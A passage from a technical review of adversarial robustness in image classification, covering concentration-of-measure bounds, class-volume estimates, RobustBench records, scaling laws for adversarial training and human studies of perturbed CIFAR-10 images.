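| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.2% | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 1.5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.7% | 29.2% | 53.0% |

The first row suggested that the MNIST network was already close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, the spread of the data left at least 24 percentage points of robust risk unexplained.

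### Half-spaces

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found much lower limits in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* by replacing the boxes with a single half-space. Expanding a half-space produces another half-space, so its probability is easy to measure. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the boundary moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights that define its direction. A good half-space therefore has a small sum of absolute weights and faces a direction in which the images vary widely. The search starts from the principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, and tilts each one towards a single coordinate.

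The Gaussian example shows how much the choice of family matters. The true minimum there is 26.0%. The half-space search found a set whose expansion held 26.4%, while the best set from the box method expanded to 89.8%. The differences on images were also large:

| Images | Standard risk | ℓ∞ budget | Minimum robust risk, boxes | Minimum robust risk, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
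| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.1 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The MNIST network with a robust risk of 10.7% no longer looks close to the limit, which is at most about 1.8%.

A theorem in the same paper helps to explain why the limits are so low. For Gaussian data that vary more in some directions than in others, and an ℓ2 budget,

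μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε/s),

where s is the largest standard deviation in any direction. A half-space that faces this direction attains the bound. With the union of balls, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 error set that grew only from 5.1% to 6.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.98. A Gaussian distribution would allow this if s were about 8. If each of the 3,072 values instead varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, s would be 0.25 and the robust risk at that budget would be at least 98%. Photographs do differ greatly from one another, but much of the difference lies in a few directions, such as overall brightness. An error set at the far end of one of these directions hardly grows.

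The half-space estimates are more reliable than the theory behind the search suggests. The theory requires about 250 million images to guarantee finding a half-space within one percentage point of the best, but missing the best one only makes the estimate too high. Once the search has chosen a half-space, 30,000 held-out images are enough to measure its expansion to within a few tenths of a point. It is therefore fairly certain that, for images like those in CIFAR-10, the spread of the data alone does not force a classifier with 5% standard risk to have a robust risk much above 6%. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier in this argument may be impossible to learn, since it is correct by definition on every image outside the half-space.

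### Errors that real classifiers make

The set that expands least may be one that no sensible classifier would get wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that for two Gaussian classes, this set is a half-space at the far end of one class, where the label is most obvious. If the class means are each 3σ from the midpoint between them, a far-end set that holds 5% of the inputs grows to 19% at a budget of σ, while a band of equal probability around the boundary between the classes grows to 26%.

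They therefore restricted the search to sets that resemble the errors of real networks, using a dataset called CIFAR-10H, which records how a group of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is

1 − (share who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If 60% of people call an image officially labelled "cat" a cat and 30% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.7. Uncertainty ranges from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. Images that leading robust networks misclassified had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, so the search considered only sets of images with an average of at least 0.17.

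At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a standard risk of 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. Its robust risk of 34% consists of 8 points from ordinary error, 2 from the spread of the data, 8 from uncertain labels and 16 that are unexplained. Apart from sampling error, the search can only overstate the contributions from data spread and uncertain labels, so the unexplained part is probably larger.

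The correction has less effect at a standard risk of 5%, where it lowers the limit from 92.4% to 91.0%. The result varied by about a point between random splits of the images, so this change is barely larger than the noise. The choice of which family of sets to search matters about as much. Zhang and Evans searched unions of small cubes, and without the label condition their limit was 1.3 points below the 93.7% that half-spaces give. They also had only 5,000 images for the search and 5,000 for the check.

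Another of their experiments suggests that ambiguous images account for little of the robust risk directly. They let a robust network decline to classify the 2% of test images with uncertainty above 0.7. Its accuracy under attack was 60.4% on the rest, compared with 59.5% on the full set. These figures imply that the declined images contributed about 1.7 percentage points of the network's 40.5% robust risk. The other 39 points came from images whose labels people mostly agree on.

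Extending the correction to other datasets would require new human labels. When Zhang and Evans used a network's confidence to find images with doubtful labels, people had all agreed with the official label for more than 30% of the images selected this way.

### The volume of an image class

The density theorem of Shafahi and colleagues needs a different measurement, because it depends on the peak density of a class, which must be high if the class fits into a small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated this volume for three collections:

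- photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed;
- photographs of 30 kinds of food;
- pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator.

For each class, they rotated the axes to match its principal components and measured the smallest box that held every image. If the box has volume V in n dimensions, the exponent λ = −ln(V)/n describes how small it is, and e^(−λ) is the typical length of a side in a cube with sides of length 1. The average exponents rose with image size:

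| Images | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Generated pictures | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For seeds, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. At 32 × 32 pixels, an exponent of 0.8 gives the box a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷.

A class that fits in this box must have a peak density of at least e^(λn), so the share of inputs that the theorem guarantees to be vulnerable is at most

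1 − exp(λn − πε²)/(2πε).

With λ = 0.8 and n = 3,072, λn is 2,458. The bound is below zero, and therefore vacuous, until πε² is almost that large, at an ε of about 28. A perturbation of that size can turn any image with this many dimensions into a uniform grey square, whereas the usual ℓ2 budgets are below 1. For seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the bound is vacuous until ε is about 160, nearly the distance between opposite corners of the cube.

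These volumes are rough estimates. A box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. The seed collection has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each one by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this step as a numerical device and do not claim that the copies represent the true distribution.

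Even 30,000 independent images would be too few for an accurate estimate in 27,648 dimensions. For Gaussian data of any shape, a sample of this size makes λ too large by about 0.4, compared with 0.03 in 3,072 dimensions. This bias would explain up to a quarter of the increase in λ with image size, and using altered copies of a few hundred photographs could make the bias worse.

None of this makes the theorem's bound informative, because at ε = 1 in 3,072 dimensions the bound is above zero only if λ is below 0.002, about 500 times smaller than the estimate for seeds.

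But the small volumes are weak evidence that a robust classifier exists. The box for the whole seed collection was also tiny, with an exponent of 0.43 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.31 at 96 × 96, so most of the 2.91 for a single class reflects how little of the cube the whole collection occupies. Under the localisation theorem of Pal and colleagues, small volume is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure the separation between classes, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

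### The same pictures with more pixels

They then tested whether larger images are easier to attack in practice. They shrank each picture in three collections to four sizes. For each collection and size, they trained a network for every combination of four designs and four kinds of training or defence, making 192 networks in total. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

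The table gives this distortion in millionths for the most robust network at each size. The last column gives it as a total ℓ2 length at the smallest and largest sizes.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

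For seeds, the typical change to a pixel value fell from 6.6 to 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. The trend also extended beyond the best networks. For food and generated pictures, all 32 combinations of network and defence needed less distortion per pixel at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64, though for a few the required distortion did not fall with every increase in resolution.

The cube theorem would suggest a steeper fall in distortion per pixel. For a class of fixed peak density, the same ℓ2 length is sufficient whatever the number of pixels. The images grew from 12,288 values to 480,000, so a fixed length would mean a 39-fold fall in distortion per pixel. It actually fell 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for food and 22-fold for generated pictures, and the total length increased in every collection.

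Having more pixels does not in itself prevent a classifier from being as robust as the networks for smaller images. As with the enlarged digits, a classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to the best 64 × 64 network, and an attack would need at least as much distortion per pixel as before. If the averaged images are close to those the small network was trained on, the combined classifier should withstand about 9 times as much distortion as the best 256 × 256 network for seeds, and 3.6 times as much for food. However, networks for smaller images were usually less accurate on clean images.

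The larger networks may therefore gain accuracy from fine detail that is easy to disturb. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks, but the averaging argument counts against geometry alone. Results from one of their four designs also count against it. This design resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before passing it to an image encoder called CLIP, so a larger picture gives the attacker more values to change but gives the encoder no more inputs. Yet fooling the ordinarily trained version on food images took 6.5 times less distortion per pixel at the largest picture size than at the smallest.

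The adversarial training in these experiments used the smallest changes that fooled the network, whereas standard adversarial training uses the most damaging changes within a fixed budget. The standard method might produce a different trend.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, show a similar pattern. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the density theorem to these attacks and prove that, if every decision region fills at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, targeting adds only about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) to the ℓ2 length in the bound. This is about 1 when V₀ is one thirtieth, whatever the image size. On food images, the mean squared distortion for a targeted attack fell from 3.6 times that of an untargeted one to 2.6 times as image size increased. They consider this consistent with the theorem, but the extra ℓ2 length rose from 1.7 to 3.2. The theorem also assumes a bounded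 density, which their volume estimates contradict.

### What measurement would settle the matter

The effect of image size would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could put the averaging step in front of the 64 × 64 networks, attack the combined classifiers at 256 × 256, and compare their clean accuracy with that of networks trained at full size. If accuracy under attack improved with little loss of clean accuracy, the weakness would come from how large-image networks are usually trained. A large drop in clean accuracy would instead suggest that the task depends on fine, fragile detail.

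Whether a robust classifier for photographs can exist depends on the best coupling between the classes over the whole distribution. A fixed collection of images is not enough to determine that coupling, and better volume estimates would not settle the question either.

A direct measurement would start from new photographs and search within 2ε of each for a realistic image that people assign to another class. The image must be realistic because one that would almost never occur adds nothing to the overlap between the classes. If many photographs had such a neighbour, and large numbers of them did not share the same few, these pairs would put a lower bound on the robust risk of every classifier. Any classifier with a proven robust risk on new photographs would give an upper bound on the lowest achievable robust risk. The spread of the data would matter only through the gap between these two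 bounds, which neither the half-space estimates nor the box volumes measure.

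## How much of the remaining robust error can be removed at the standard budget?

The best networks for CIFAR-10 still fail on about a quarter of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Most of this error looks removable in principle, because people can still recognise about 70% of the perturbed images that fool a leading network. In the rest, about 7% of the test set, the original label no longer clearly fits the picture. Larger networks and more training images reduce the error, but very slowly.

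### The current records

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack. The network that Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 has a robust accuracy of 59.5% on the leaderboard. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) audited the leaderboard's 186 networks, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 75.28%. That entry came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), as did the top ImageNet entry, which had 62.12% at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

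The newest network in the audit dates from 2024, and the leaderboard omits some strong results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) nearly matched the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy, with much better accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) scored well above the best leaderboard entry with a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion web images.

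| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues | 78.8% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, and no robust network in Bunzel's audit matches them. Part of the difference comes from network design. When Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary networks of the same design, the average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and budget.

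### What an attack suite can prove

AutoAttack runs four searches on each image. Two follow the gradients of different losses. The third looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs. If any search finds a change within the budget that produces a wrong label, the image counts as a robust error.

Any error an attack finds is certain, but attacks can miss others, so the reported robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value. For example, Carmon and colleagues measured 62.5% robust accuracy for their network with their own attack, about three points higher than its accuracy under AutoAttack.

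Attacks tailored to one defence can lower its score much further. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the designers of most of them had already tested them against tailored attacks.

The current CIFAR-10 record deserves some caution for the same reason. Amini and colleagues took a trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy and added a step before each activation function. The step replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average. This blocks small adversarial changes, but it also removes the gradient that a gradient-based attack follows. AutoAttack includes a random search that needs no gradients, which offers some protection against a false result. Still, the added 1.57 points are less certain than the original 73.71%.

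Mistakes can also make a defence look too weak. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack whose code allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the stated budget.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented the 73.71% network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training that account for the quality of the training images. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

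They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images, which image generators had produced to resemble CIFAR-10. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and equals 0 for a perfect match. Their seven generator settings had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. For N parameters, D images and an FID of F, the fitted formula is

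loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89·(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48·(1 + F)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third remains however large both become. A straight line then converts the loss into accuracy under attack:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, the loss is 0.48 and the robust accuracy is 89.8%. This is the predicted plateau near 90%.

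The formula fits their record network well. That network had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million generated images, for which the formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 74%. The terms also give a rough division of the other 26 percentage points:

| Change, made in this order | Robust error removed |
|---|---|
| Unlimited parameters | 4 points |
| Unlimited images of the same quality | 6 points |
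| Perfect images | 6 points |
| Error that remains | 10 points |

These gains require an enormous amount of compute. Each training step already takes nine times as much as in ordinary training, mainly because of the ten-step search for a harmful change. With the best split of compute between parameters and images, halving the first two terms of the formula takes about 370 times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. According to the formula, the best use of that compute would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion perfect images.

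The plateau is less certain than the fit. All the networks had a robust accuracy below about 75%, so the 90% plateau is a long extrapolation. The straight line cannot hold down to zero loss, where it gives an accuracy of 126%. If it begins to flatten before the loss reaches 0.48, the plateau is lower. A second formula in the same paper has a final loss of 0.52, which puts the plateau at about 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks and one training method, so another method could have a different limit.

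### Progress since the scaling laws

The CIFAR-10 record has risen by less than two points since then, which is consistent with the slow gains the formula predicts. There has been more progress on models that learn from images and text together. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained such a model adversarially from the start instead of adapting a finished one. Without training on ImageNet's labels, it classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. OpenAI's CLIP, a model of this kind trained without adversarial examples, scored 76.6% and 0%.

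Another approach is to use more compute when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that this can make vision-language models considerably more robust, if their training has prepared them to keep following security instructions under attack.

### Perturbed images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the predicted plateau came from a flaw in their formula or in the benchmark. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions of these images, and the three people also classified the originals.

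On average, the people were right on 64% of the perturbed images, about 25 percentage points less than on the originals. GPT-4 was right on 44%. If people would correctly classify all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.5%. The claim that people also misclassify about 10% of perturbed images is based on this estimate.

Somewhat fewer images had lost their original label. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants were right, or if one was right with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network, whether confidently or hesitantly, such as a dog where the original showed a horse. The others no longer showed any clear object.

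People also misjudged about 11% of the original images, so the attack did not cause all of these failures. Across the whole test set, the perturbations lowered average human accuracy by roughly 6.6 points. But the attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might change the apparent class of many more images. These figures are rough because they come from only three people, all from the research team.

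The 90% plateau is close to the human accuracy of 90.5%, which suggests, but does not show, that the two have the same cause. The formula's remaining loss could come partly from the training method, and the alternative formula gives a plateau more than three points below the human result.

The evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues supports the claim that a classifier which agrees with people cannot get a perfect score on this benchmark. It does not support their broader conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible there. The correct label for a horse picture remains "horse" even after a perturbation makes it look like a dog, so a classifier that gave the label "horse" to everything within 8/255 of a horse photograph would be marked correct. Yang and colleagues measured enough separation between CIFAR-10 classes for such a classifier to exist on the collected images.

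### When a classifier is too insensitive

A classifier can therefore reach a higher robust accuracy by ignoring changes that alter the correct label. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and people call everything below 2 red and everything above it blue. The dataset contains only red inputs between 0 and 1 and blue inputs between 6 and 7. A classifier that switches from red to blue at 3.5 withstands every change smaller than 2.5, the most that any classifier can achieve on these data. But if an adversary moves an input from 1 to 3, people call it blue while the classifier still labels it red.

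A classifier that switches at 2 agrees with people everywhere, but the benchmark rates it as less robust because a change slightly larger than 1 can alter its answer. The best classifier switches at 3.5 under the corrupted-instance definition of risk and at 2 under the error-region definition.

Florian Tramèr, Jens Behrmann and co-workers studied this failure in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small changes to handwritten digits that changed which digit people saw but not a robust network's answer. Some of the networks were provably robust to changes of that size, so they were guaranteed to keep their original answer even though it was now wrong. The researchers also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more prone to this opposite error.

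To score perfectly on CIFAR-10, a network would have to give the original label to the roughly 280 pictures in which most people saw the same wrong class as Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Once networks approach human-level robust accuracy, further gains could mean they are getting worse at recognising what a picture shows.

### Data, size or training

Current networks are still far below that level. The main evidence suggests that the error people do not share comes from a lack of varied training images, at least with present training methods.

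Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that adversarial training can continue for too long. Robust error on the training images keeps falling, while robust error on new images reaches a minimum and then rises, a pattern called robust overfitting. Stopping training at the minimum gave about as much robustness as almost all the improved training algorithms of the time. A network too small to fit its training images would not behave this way, so network size was not the main limit in those experiments.

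Generated images greatly reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on different mixtures of real and generated images. These are some of the results, using a weaker attack than AutoAttack:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
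| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The first row probably exaggerates the benefit, because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early and the network trained on only 50,000 images. With generated images, by contrast, tripling the length of training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.5%. A larger network without longer training reached 72.2%, and a larger network with five times as much training gave the 74.97% result.

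The results on ImageNet are similar. Wang, Li and colleagues found that replacing a large network with a larger one improved clean accuracy from 75.0% to 76.7% but left robust accuracy at about 55%. When they used a dataset ten times as big and trained for longer, the same increase in network size raised robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.5%. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues likewise beat an earlier record by almost a percentage point, using the same compute to train a network less than a third as large on more images.

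Yet the generator that Wu and colleagues used was itself trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so it could not add facts about cats or ships that were absent from those images. Its design may have supplied useful assumptions about what pictures look like, but much of the information that made the classifier more robust must already have been in the original data, and ordinary adversarial training failed to extract it. The sample-complexity theorems concern what any learner could extract, so these gains do not show that 50,000 images are too few for every possible learner.

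The attack used in training also matters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the compute needed to protect spam classifiers built from language models. To hold a strong attack's success rate below 10%, compute had to grow roughly as the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

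For images, a single experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would train a network adversarially on a fixed set of generated images, then attack it on the training images, new images from the same generator, and new photographs. People would then classify all the perturbed images that fooled the network.

- Errors that people share belong to the budget or to images that were unclear from the start.
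- Other errors on the training images mean that the network is too small or that training has not found good parameters. Repeating the experiment with a larger network would help to tell which.
- An increase in error from the training images to new generated ones measures the shortage of images.
- A further increase from generated images to photographs measures the generator's flaws.

A second training run could replace the generated images with the same number of new, labelled photographs. If the resulting network were much more robust, the original 50,000 images, or the generator's use of them, would have been limiting robustness. If it were only slightly more robust, the remaining error would have to come from the network, its training or the budget.

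### A budget that would make the benchmark solvable

A classifier that sees as people do could solve the benchmark if the budget were small enough for people to classify perturbed images as well as clean ones. For CIFAR-10, the largest such budget is below 8/255, but its value is unknown because Bartoldson and colleagues tested people only at 8/255. Repeating their study at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 would narrow the range. The attacks should target the most robust networks available, since they cite evidence that perturbations made for robust networks fool people more easily.

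They propose keeping the budget and removing the 727 invalid images instead. On the remaining 9,273, their network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy is 96.5%, a gap of 17 points. But they found the invalid images by attacking one network. An attack on another network would change different pixels and could make some of the remaining images invalid.

Using a smaller budget for every image avoids this problem but makes the test easier than necessary, because many images remain clear at 8/255. A more demanding test would give each image its own budget, just below the smallest change found to alter the class people see.
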